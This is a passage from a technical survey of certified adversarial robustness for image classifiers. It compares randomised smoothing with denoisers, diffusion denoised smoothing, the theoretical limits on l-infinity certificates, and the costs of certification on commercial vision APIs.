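| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 13% | 19% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 0% | 10% | 13% | 13% |

Cohen and colleagues reported 49% for ImageNet at radius 0.5, slightly less than the 52% here. By either figure, the denoiser achieves well over half the certified accuracy of noise training at that radius, without changing the classifier. With full access to the classifier on CIFAR-10, it comes within four percentage points of noise training at every radius in the table.

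The results are much weaker at large radii. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, the denoiser certifies about a third as many images as noise training does. Heavier noise destroys more detail, so the denoised images look less like the ones the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) tested a newer kind of denoiser on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the distance between original and denoised images grew steadily with σ.

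Some of the query-only figures for CIFAR-10 are also less useful than they look. At radius 1.5, the smoothed classifier certifies 10% of images and correctly labels only 16% of unaltered ones. A classifier that always answered "cat" would certify the same 10% at any radius up to the sampling cap.

The method also doesn't save much computation if there is only one classifier to protect. Training the ImageNet denoiser on squared error took about 9 hours on four graphics cards, and fine-tuning it for stability on the ResNet-50 took another 42. Cohen and colleagues needed about three days on four cards to train a whole classifier on noisy images. The saving comes from using one denoiser for many classifiers.

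Salman and colleagues used two common denoiser designs and expected better ones to improve the results. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) notes that if the denoised image nearly always matched the original, accuracy on noisy copies would approach the classifier's ordinary accuracy. It then replaces the custom denoiser with a diffusion model. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still builds its base classifiers by putting a denoiser in front of a classifier.

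### Stability training through queries alone

Zhang and colleagues remove the need for a surrogate by estimating gradients from the classifier's outputs. They change its input slightly and measure how much the loss changes. Repeating this in many directions gives an approximate gradient for training the denoiser.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an accurate estimate takes thousands of queries per image. With only 192 random directions, the estimates were so erratic that certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 19.16%. Zhang and colleagues then inserted an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each image to 192 numbers and expands it again. They treated the expanding half as part of the target, so 192 queries were enough to test every number separately. Certified accuracy rose to 54.87%, higher than the 51.74% they obtained for denoised smoothing with full access but slightly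 below the 56% that Salman and colleagues had reported.

*Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2023) improved the denoiser by using a U-Net, whose shortcut connections carry fine detail around the compressed middle layers. Certified accuracy was 61.32% at radius 0.25, about the same as the 61.20% the paper lists for a classifier trained with noise.

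However, this kind of training is impractical with a paid service because it requires so many queries. Zhang and colleagues trained for 600 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with 192 queries per image in each epoch, or about 5.8 billion queries in total. Surrogates are less accurate stand-ins for the service's classifier, but training on them requires no queries to it.

### Four commercial services

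Salman and colleagues also tried their method on four image-labelling services whose models are secret: Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition and Clarifai. They made 100 noisy copies (σ = 0.25) of each of 100 random ImageNet test images, ran the copies through a denoiser and sent the results to every service. Each service returns a list of labels with confidence scores, and they counted the top label as the service's vote for that copy.

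Salman and colleagues compared a denoiser trained on squared error, denoisers fine-tuned for stability on the three ResNets, and no denoiser. On all four public image-labelling services, smoothing with either kind of denoiser certified more images than smoothing without one. The stability-trained denoisers generally did best, even though they had not been trained on any of the services' models. As far as Salman and colleagues knew, this was the first certified defence for a public image-labelling service.

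The demonstration used only 100 test images, so a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. Counting only the top label may also have split votes unnecessarily. If a service labels some noisy copies of a photograph "dog" and others "mammal", both labels are right, but neither may win by enough for a certificate.

The number of noisy copies was the tightest limit on the certified radius. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, sampling caps the radius at 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/100)) ≈ 0.375, and an image with fewer than 66 matching votes gets no certificate. A radius of 0.375 covers a change of 95 levels to a single pixel value. If the change is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, the same radius covers only a quarter of a level per value, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

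More copies raise the cap, and Salman and colleagues confirmed on Azure that 1,000 copies gave higher certified accuracy than 100. But the user pays for every copy. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists $0.001 per image for the first million images a month, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists $1.50 per 1,000 images after the first 1,000, which are free. The table applies these rates to a single image.

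| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius at σ = 0.25 | Cost on AWS | Cost on Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, without smoothing | none | $0.001 | $0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.375 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | $1 | $1.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | $10 | $15 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | $100 | $150 |

These prices exclude the small first vote that chooses the label. A user who wants only a label, without a radius, still has to pay for a vote, because a single answer from the service has no guarantee. Training the denoiser by Zhang and colleagues' method would take 5.8 billion queries and cost about $1.4 million even at $0.00025 per image, the lowest rate in AWS's examples.

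The certificate covers the whole wrapped classifier, which consists of the noise, the denoiser, the service and the vote. The service alone is as vulnerable as before, so an attacker who can send it an image directly faces no defence. A provider could offer the wrapped version, but would have to run its model at least 100 times for each request.

A certificate also holds only for the model that cast the votes. If the provider updates the model, the user has to collect new votes, and may not know that anything has changed. The service may also disappear. Microsoft will retire Azure's Image Analysis service on 25 September 2028, according to a staff moderator's reply to CoreyK-2554 (2026), in *Is Azure Computer Vision v3.2 READ API being retired in 2028?*

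## What changed when diffusion models became the denoiser?

Salman and colleagues had to train their own denoisers, one for each noise level. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues instead used a diffusion model that other researchers had already trained to generate pictures. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, they put it in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier, changed neither model, and certified 71.1% of test images at ℓ2 radius 0.5, compared with 33% for Salman and colleagues. Later tests suggest that a little under half of this gain came from the diffusion model and the rest from a much stronger classifier.

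### Matching the noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, it receives a picture mixed with Gaussian noise and has to predict the noise. The mixture at step t is

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where x is the clean picture and ε is standard Gaussian noise. The number α_t (unrelated to the failure probability α) falls from almost 1 at the first step, where the picture is nearly clean, to almost 0 at the last, where little but noise remains. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards through the steps.

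Randomised smoothing makes its noisy copies as x + σε, without fading the picture. Multiplying a copy by √α_t fades the picture by the right amount and leaves noise of strength √α_t · σ. This matches the model's training data if

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t

Carlini and colleagues call their method diffusion denoised smoothing. It has four steps:

1. Find the step t that satisfies this equation for the chosen σ.
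2. Multiply each noisy copy by √α_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once and remove the noise it predicts, which leaves an estimate of the clean picture.
4. Pass the estimate to the classifier and count its label as one vote.

Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the standard 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 becomes 1.0 on their scale. The equation then gives α_t = 0.5, and the second step multiplies every value by √0.5 ≈ 0.71. As with a custom denoiser, the certificate needs no new proof.

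Lee had tried a similar method in 2021 and certified 41% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Lee certified 42%, barely more than the 41% that Salman and colleagues certified. Carlini and colleagues think diffusion models at the time were not good enough.

### Results on ImageNet

The diffusion model had 552 million parameters, and the classifier, BEiT-large, had 305 million. The classifier was 88.6% accurate without smoothing. The test used 1,000 images and 10,000 noisy copies of each. The last column gives the best result at each radius among networks that other researchers had trained specially for smoothing.

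| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified, diffusion model | Certified, custom denoiser | Certified, best specially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 33% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 14% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 77.1% | 38.1% | 6% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 60.0% | 29.5% | not reported | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 60.0% | 13.1% | not reported | 23.4% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 30 percentage points over denoised smoothing, which is measured against Lee's 41%. The improvement over Salman and colleagues' 33% is 38 points. The paper also claims to beat every other certified defence up to radius 2, but its table lists an ensemble that did slightly better at radii 1.5 and 2.0.

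Clean accuracy also improved. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed BEiT-large classifier labelled 82.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 67% for Cohen and colleagues' network. Smoothing lowered BEiT-large's accuracy by less than six percentage points.

At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is 71.1% at radius 0.5 and zero at radius 1.0. At σ = 0.5, it is 38.1% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2.0. Both zeros occur because the sampling cap limits the radius that can be certified. With 10,000 noisy copies, the limit is about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

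At σ = 1.0 the cap is 3.2, so an image reaches radius 3.0 only if at least 9,997 of the 10,000 copies get the right label. Most of the specially trained networks were certified with 100,000 copies per image, which allows about 100 wrong labels, but this explains little of their ten-point lead at radius 3.0. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) certified Cohen and colleagues' network with 10,000 copies and reported a certified accuracy of 10.4% at that radius, compared with the original 12%.

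### Better denoiser or better classifier?

BEiT-large has more than ten times as many parameters as the ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues protected, and it was trained on more images. Zhang and colleagues tested the diffusion model with both classifiers, and also trained both on noisy images without a denoiser. The table includes Salman and colleagues' result for comparison.

| Classifier | Preparation for noise | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
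|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Custom denoiser | 33% | 14% | not reported | not reported |
| ResNet-50 | Diffusion model | 49.0% | 33.0% | 17.4% | 8.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Training on noise | 48.6% | 37.0% | 18.4% | 10.4% |
| BEiT-large | Diffusion model | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| BEiT-large | Training on noise | 70.2% | 51.8% | 32.0% | 17.0% |

At radius 0.5, the diffusion model adds 16 points to the ResNet-50's certified accuracy, and switching to BEiT-large adds another 22. At that radius, using the diffusion model works about as well as training either classifier on noise, but at radius 3.0 it does somewhat worse. So the 14-point lead over earlier specially trained networks came mostly from the classifier. The denoiser's advantage is that it makes a large pretrained classifier usable without retraining.

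The results on CIFAR-10 are similar. The first two rows of the next table use the 110-layer ResNet that Salman and colleagues used. The Wide-ResNet is a stronger network trained only on CIFAR-10, while the vision transformer (ViT) was also trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset. To fine-tune a classifier, Carlini and colleagues trained it a little further on CIFAR-10 images that they had noised and then denoised.

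| Denoiser and classifier | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom denoiser, ResNet-110 | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Diffusion model, ResNet-110 | 62.0% | 45.8% | 32.6% | 25.0% |
| Diffusion model, Wide-ResNet | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Diffusion model, ViT | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion model, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
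| Diffusion model, fine-tuned ViT | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

With the same type of classifier, the diffusion model improves certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by only about five points. But this comparison favours the custom denoiser, which was trained using the classifier's gradients. Salman and colleagues' denoiser for query-only access reached a certified accuracy of just 20%.

The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet does at least as well as the unchanged ViT at every radius, so brief fine-tuning can make up for the lack of extra data. The ViT gains less from fine-tuning, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to its greater tolerance of the distortions that denoising leaves.

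### One denoising step or many

Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in a single diffusion step than on images denoised using all the steps, even though the full process generates sharper pictures.

The earlier example with cats at 1 and dogs at −1 shows why. A noisy copy with the value 0.1 has a 69% chance of having started as a cat. A single step returns the average, 0.38, like a blurred picture that still looks more like a cat. The full process adds fresh noise at every step and ends at one of the possible originals, chosen at random. Even a perfect diffusion model would return a sharp picture of a dog in 31% of runs, and a classifier can't correct this because the picture shows a dog.

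Carlini and colleagues saw the same thing in photographs. At σ = 1.0, one step gave blurred but mostly faithful images. The full process gave realistic images with details that were not in the originals, which sometimes changed what the images showed. Carlini and colleagues call this "hallucination" and suspect that it explains the method's weak results at large radii. The noisy image already contains all the remaining information about the original, and adding more noise can only destroy some of it.

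The random noise causes the problem, not the number of steps. A deterministic sampler also works through many noise levels but adds no fresh noise. In the example, it would move every value above zero to 1 and every value below zero to −1, as the ideal denoiser does. Carlini and colleagues tested such a sampler on CIFAR-10 by measuring how often the classifier labelled a denoised image correctly.

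| Classifier and denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, one step | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide-ResNet, deterministic sampler | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| ViT, one step | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| ViT, deterministic sampler | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

The Wide-ResNet gains the most, particularly under heavy noise. But certification takes a lot of compute, because the sampler runs the diffusion model 35 times for every noisy copy and each certificate needs thousands of copies.

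### Training on many noise levels

When the method uses only one denoising step, a diffusion model does the same job as a custom denoiser. The diffusion model learns to minimise squared error, while Salman and colleagues got their best results from denoisers trained for stability, so the loss function doesn't explain why the diffusion model is better. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the advantage came from training on many noise levels, and trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 to check. The table shows how often the ViT correctly labelled images denoised by four of these models.

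| Noise levels in training | Accuracy at σ = 0.25 | Accuracy at σ = 0.5 | Accuracy at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0.5 | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Everything from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| Full range of a normal diffusion model | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

A denoiser trained only at σ = 0.5 scored 60.1% at that noise level, compared with 72.3% for one trained to handle other levels as well. It was also almost useless at the other two levels. A normal diffusion model works at every level, so a user can change σ without retraining.

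### Voting on each noisy copy

Voting can also reduce the damage from hallucination. *DensePure* (2022) runs the full random process several times on each noisy copy, classifies every result and takes the most common label as that copy's vote. In the example, one run on the value 0.1 returns a cat 69% of the time, while a majority of five runs return cats 82% of the time.

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. If a single run were right 40% of the time, a majority of five would be right only 32% of the time. This may explain why, in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but lowered clean accuracy.

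In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) compared DensePure with one-step denoising on ImageNet, using the same ViT for both. At radius 0.5, DensePure certified 57.0% with one run per copy and 64.6% with five, while one-step denoising certified 61.0%. At radius 1.0, one-step denoising certified 41.4%, more than either version of DensePure, which reached 38.4% with five runs. DensePure with five runs also took more than 13 times as long as one-step denoising.

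DiffSmooth denoises each noisy copy of the input once, makes several new copies of the result with milder noise, and averages the classifier's probabilities over them. The class with the highest average gets one vote. Repeating the classification takes much less computation than repeating the denoising. One-step denoising of 10,000 copies took 553 seconds, while classifying them with a ResNet-50 took 11 seconds.

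Adding milder noise back after denoising works only with a classifier trained on noisy images, so the method loses the convenience of using an existing classifier unchanged. Such classifiers do badly on denoised images because they were trained on noisy ones. Putting the diffusion model in front of the noise-trained BEiT-large reduced its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 70.2% to 60.2%. Adding the milder noise back raised it to 77.2%.

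### Fine-tuning on denoised images

After one-step denoising, the image differs from the original in a simple way. If ε is the noise that smoothing added and ε̂ is the diffusion model's prediction of it, the denoised image is

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.4, σ is 1.0 on the diffusion model's scale, and the noise at that pixel is 0.5. If the model predicts noise of 0.3, the denoised pixel is 0.4 + 1.0 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.6. Hedayatnia and colleagues call the mismatch such errors create between training images and denoised images a covariate shift. Fine-tuning trains the classifier to handle these errors, but some denoised images no longer show the original object.

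Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, leave hallucinated images out of training, because a picture of a cat that denoising has turned into a dog would teach the classifier to call dogs "cat". They count a denoised image as hallucinated if the classifier mislabels it, and repeat this check throughout training as the classifier improves. They also train on adversarially altered versions of denoised images, but only for originals whose denoised copies all pass the check.

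The second filter is essential. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the full method certified 32.5% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 28.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. When Jang and colleagues applied the adversarial training to every image, the figure fell to 10.2%, about the score of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

The method lowers clean accuracy because the check also discards recognisable images that the classifier gets wrong. In the same test, it was 54.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 48.1% with the new method. Removing the filter on ordinary training images raised it to 52.4%. This resembles the trade-off between easy and hard images that Sun and colleagues found in other training methods.

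Hedayatnia and colleagues look for noise that makes the denoised image harder to classify. For each training image, they draw random noise, adjust it in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, denoise the noisy image and train the classifier on the result. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, this certified 46.6% of 500 test images at radius 1.0, compared with 42.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 23.0% for the unchanged classifier.

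Avoiding the worst images and seeking out difficult ones can both help, because the two approaches concern different kinds of image. Jang and colleagues want to remove images that have lost their original content. Hedayatnia and colleagues usually adjust the noise by only one small step, so most of their difficult images probably still show the right object and are correctly labelled.

### One model for both jobs

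Some diffusion models take a class label as an extra input and tend to denoise a picture better if the label is right. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) use this to classify pictures without a separate classifier. They denoise each noisy copy once without a label. Then they add more noise to the copy, denoise it again with each possible label, and measure how far each result is from the unlabelled one. The label with the smallest total distance over many noise levels gets that copy's vote.

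Chen and colleagues also proved that a diffusion classifier resists small perturbations even without randomised smoothing. However, this proof can't certify a radius above 0.39, and the average certified radius was only 0.156. With smoothing, they certified 82.2% of 512 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5, 54.5% at 0.75 and 38.2% at 1.0. Each figure is higher than that of Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT, even though the diffusion model had no extra training data.

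The method needs a separate calculation for every label, which is a serious problem with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Chen and colleagues first rule out unlikely labels with a rough calculation. They certified 38.3% of images at radius 0.5, but tested only 64 × 64 images because no diffusion model that accepts labels was available at 256 × 256.

Lei and colleagues instead train one network to classify noisy images directly, borrowing only the noise schedule of a diffusion model. First, the network learns to give similar internal representations to two versions of an image with slightly different amounts of noise, and different representations to different images. Repeating this over neighbouring noise levels links even very noisy images to their clean originals. The researchers then fine-tune the network with class labels. Each noisy copy takes only one pass through one network because the method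 never produces a denoised picture.

### The strongest ImageNet results

The table compares diffusion denoised smoothing with the later methods with reported results on full-size ImageNet images: confidence-aware fine-tuning (Jang and colleagues), the joint network (Lei and colleagues) and worst-case noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues).

| Method | Training needed | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
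|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoised smoothing (2022) | None | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | – | 13.1% |
| DiffSmooth (2023) | Classifier, on noisy images | 500 | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 31.4% | 24.8% |
| Confidence-aware fine-tuning (2024) | 1% of the classifier's parameters | 1,000 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% | 30.7% | – |
| Joint network (2025) | New network | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 25.0% | – |
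| Worst-case noise (2025) | Classifier, on denoised images | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures from radius 1.0 upwards. But they tested only 100 images, which gives each figure a standard error of four or five percentage points, so most of their lead over DiffSmooth could be chance. Results for the same method can also vary between tests. When *Dual Randomized Smoothing* repeated diffusion denoised smoothing with the same types of diffusion model and classifier, certified accuracy was 52.4% at radius 1.0, two points below the original figure, and 24.0% at radius 2.0, more than five points below.

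The classifiers also differ in size. Jang et al. and Hedayatnia et al. used classifiers with 87 million parameters, less than a third as many as BEiT-large. With its classifier left unchanged, Hedayatnia et al.'s system certified 62% at radius 0.5 and 13% at radius 3.0. Ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images raised these figures to 68% and 22%, and fine-tuning with worst-case noise raised them to 74% and 29%. On these 100 images, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for half or more of the improvement at both radii.

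## What can noise not certify, and do deterministic networks do better?

Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives certificates in the ℓ2 norm, while the most common threat model for images is an ℓ∞ budget. If an attacker changes each of d input values by at most ε, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d. A certificate with ℓ2 radius r therefore covers every ℓ∞ attack up to

ε = r/√d

An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.33/255, which is less than one pixel level. On CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55, the same ℓ2 radius guarantees about 2.3/255.

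The conversion is useful on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned vision transformer certified 65.5% of images at radius 0.5, so it certifies at least that share at 2/255. Networks trained for that budget do about as well, with deterministic guarantees and less training data. At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports that diffusion denoised smoothing with σ = 1.0 certifies only 7.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.75, while interval-trained networks certify about 35% at 8/255.

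No proof based on vote shares alone can improve on r/√d for Gaussian noise, because the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved is already the largest such a proof can give in every direction, including an equal shift of every value.

### Other kinds of noise

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would suit other norms. They were right about the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the values. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) drew each noise value uniformly between −λ and λ. If the top class gets a share p of the votes, the certified ℓ1 radius is λ(2p − 1). On ImageNet, uniform noise certified 55% of images at ℓ1 radius 0.5 and 25% at radius 4.0. The best earlier method, which used Laplace noise, certified 48% and 14%.

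Smoothing struggles to certify ℓ∞ robustness because independent noise averages out across an image, while an attack can shift every value in the same direction. Suppose an attacker brightens each of the d values by ε, and the base classifier depends only on their sum. The attack raises the sum by εd, but the noise changes it by only about σ√d because positive and negative values mostly cancel. For an ImageNet image with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.5, these changes are about 2,361 and 194, so the noise cannot hide the attack. A real classifier might not work like this, but the smoothing proof has to hold for every base classifier.

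Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, turned this argument into a limit. They assume that the noise values are independent and come from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. If the top class has a vote share pA of at least one half and the runner-up has pB, the certifiable ℓ∞ radius is at most

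(σ/(2√(2d))) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB)

For pA = 0.75 and pB = 0.25, this is 1.41σ/√d. Certifying 4/255 on ImageNet would therefore require a σ of at least 4.3, more than four times the range from black to white. Gaussian noise would need a σ of 9.0.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, also allow noise that is correlated between pixels. They assume that the noise protects every base classifier whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than some gap g. The average variance per input value must then be at least

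ε²d(1 − g)/(800g²)

which grows in proportion to the number of values. The constant 800 makes this a weak limit at practical sizes, and Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise it. For ImageNet at 4/255 with a gap of 0.5, the formula requires a standard deviation of only about 0.30, which is an ordinary noise level. So the theorem doesn't rule out correlated noise that works at ImageNet's size, although nobody has found any.

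The theorem of Yang and colleagues covers the widest range of methods because it lets the noise distribution vary freely between inputs. It needs an assumption about accuracy, because noise strong enough to erase every image would make any classifier constant and therefore robust. The theorem assumes that for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier has noticeably different vote shares on the two. Under this condition, the certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. In ℓ1 and ℓ2 the radius need not shrink, but it can't grow with d. Gaussian noise matches these limits up to a constant factor.

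### Ways round the limits

Structure in the data helps to some extent. Cohen and colleagues noted that larger pictures stay recognisable under stronger noise. Enlarging a 56 × 56 image to 224 × 224 turns each pixel into a 4 × 4 block. A classifier can average the 16 pixels in each block, which reduces the noise by a factor of four, so it can tolerate four times as much noise and its ℓ2 radius grows fourfold. But √d also grows fourfold, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Higher resolution therefore doesn't have to weaken an ℓ∞ certificate, but it doesn't strengthen one. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' theorem, because enlarging images also quadruples the ℓ2 distance between them.

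All three theorems assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares at one input. More information about the base classifier can rule out the worst cases. For example, the earlier classifier returned "dog" only between −0.53 and 0.53. At x = 0 with σ = 1, "cat" got about 60% of the votes and a certified radius of only 0.24, although its true radius was unlimited. A second vote with σ = 2 would give "cat" 79%. The half-space classifier that limits the radius would give it only 55%, so the second vote rules out that half-space as the base classifier.

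*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) bases its certificates on votes under two noise distributions and proves that, under certain assumptions, the ℓ2 radius can grow in proportion to √d. Dividing by √d would then give an ℓ∞ radius that doesn't shrink as images get larger. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* instead uses a limit on how fast the base classifier's output can change. Collecting such information can be slow. Yang and colleagues mention a method that computes many statistics of the base classifier and takes 100 times as long as methods that use only the vote share.

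*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) divides the d input dimensions into two groups, of sizes m and n, and smooths each separately. Its upper limit on the ℓ2 radius is proportional to 1/√m + 1/√n instead of 1/√d. With equal groups, the limit is 2.8 times as large, but it still falls at the same rate as d grows.

### One noise level for all radii

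Even in ℓ2, no single noise level works well at both small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, an unrelated method with the same name, tests diffusion denoised smoothing on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.25, the classifier labelled 86.6% of unaltered images correctly and certified 57.0% at radius 0.5, but none at radius 1.0. At σ = 1.0, it certified 4.9% at radius 2.0, but only 32.2% at radius 0.5, and its clean accuracy was 48.0%. Published tables often use the best σ for each radius, which hides this trade-off because the figures come from several classifiers.

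The best σ also varies from image to image, but trying several noise levels on each image and using the one that gives the largest radius breaks the proof. Suppose this rule chooses σ = 0.5 for an image, and "cat" gets 90% of the votes, which gives a radius of 0.64. An attacker moves the image by 0.1, and the rule now chooses σ = 0.25. At that level, most of the noisy copies might be labelled "dog". The certificate covers only votes at σ = 0.5, which the system no longer uses. Wong and colleagues' cascades failed similarly, because a small change to the image could change which network answered.

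Letting σ change only slowly between neighbouring images doesn't solve this. On ImageNet, noise has an ℓ2 length of about 194 when σ = 0.50 and about 198 when σ = 0.51. The lengths of individual noise vectors vary by only about 0.35 around these values, so a worst-case base classifier could tell from the length which σ the system used and answer accordingly. Súkeník and colleagues (2022), cited in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, showed that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma allow σ to vary very little.

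### How Dual Randomized Smoothing repairs the proof

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* requires σ to stay constant only near each image. It uses two smoothed classifiers. An estimator chooses a noise level from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and the main classifier then predicts the label using that level. The estimator always uses the same amount of noise, so the usual theorem gives a radius within which its choice can't change.

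Suppose the estimator chooses σ = 0.5 with a certified radius of 0.9, and the main classifier answers "cat" at that noise level with a certified radius of 0.64. Neither output changes for any perturbation shorter than 0.64, so the certified radius of the whole system is the smaller of the two. Each vote has at most a 0.05% chance of failing, so the total failure probability is at most 0.1%, even if the two failures are related. The researchers also verified their theorems with the proof checker Lean.

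They certified the training images at every noise level on the list, using only 100 noisy copies per image, and trained the estimator to favour the levels that gave large radii. They then fine-tuned the main classifier on noise levels chosen by the estimator. The table shows the results on ImageNet with a diffusion model as the denoiser. Multiscale, an earlier method, always uses the largest noise level at which it can certify the image.

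| Method | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed noise | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, unchanged classifier | 0.5 or 1.0 | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
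| Dual, fine-tuned | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The paper reports relative improvements over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which are absolute gains of 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. Without any fine-tuning, a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than the fine-tuned dual system at every radius up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1.0 does better than it at radius 2.0. The dual system's advantage is that one classifier covers the whole range, so it reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

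Part of the loss comes from the estimator. It has to work under noise at least as strong as the highest level on the list, and if its certified radius is small, the whole system's is too.

### The cost of votes

A smoothed classifier must run the network many times for every image. Cohen and colleagues predict from 100 noisy copies of the image, which is fast enough for many uses but takes 100 times the work of an ordinary prediction. A certificate takes 1,000 times as much work as that 100-copy prediction. Using 1,000 copies instead of 100 for a prediction reduced abstentions on ImageNet from 12% to 4%.

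A diffusion model makes each pass slower. At the denoising speed in the DiffSmooth experiments, a prediction from 100 copies takes five to six seconds, and certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images with 10,000 copies each would take about 320 days on one graphics card. Choosing the noise level also adds time. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies, the dual system took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

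Far fewer than 100,000 noisy copies are often enough. If 90% of the copies agree and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.63 with 100,000 copies and 0.56 with 1,000, a reduction of only about a tenth. Large radii still need many copies, because the number of copies limits the radius that can be certified.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reviews several attempts to reduce the number of copies. Some methods decide during certification how many copies an image needs, and others use statistical bounds to stop early. One replaces the vote with a learned prediction of the vote counts, which is fast but gives no formal guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes "proxy certificates" that take less computation and have marginal guarantees, meaning that they hold on average over inputs.

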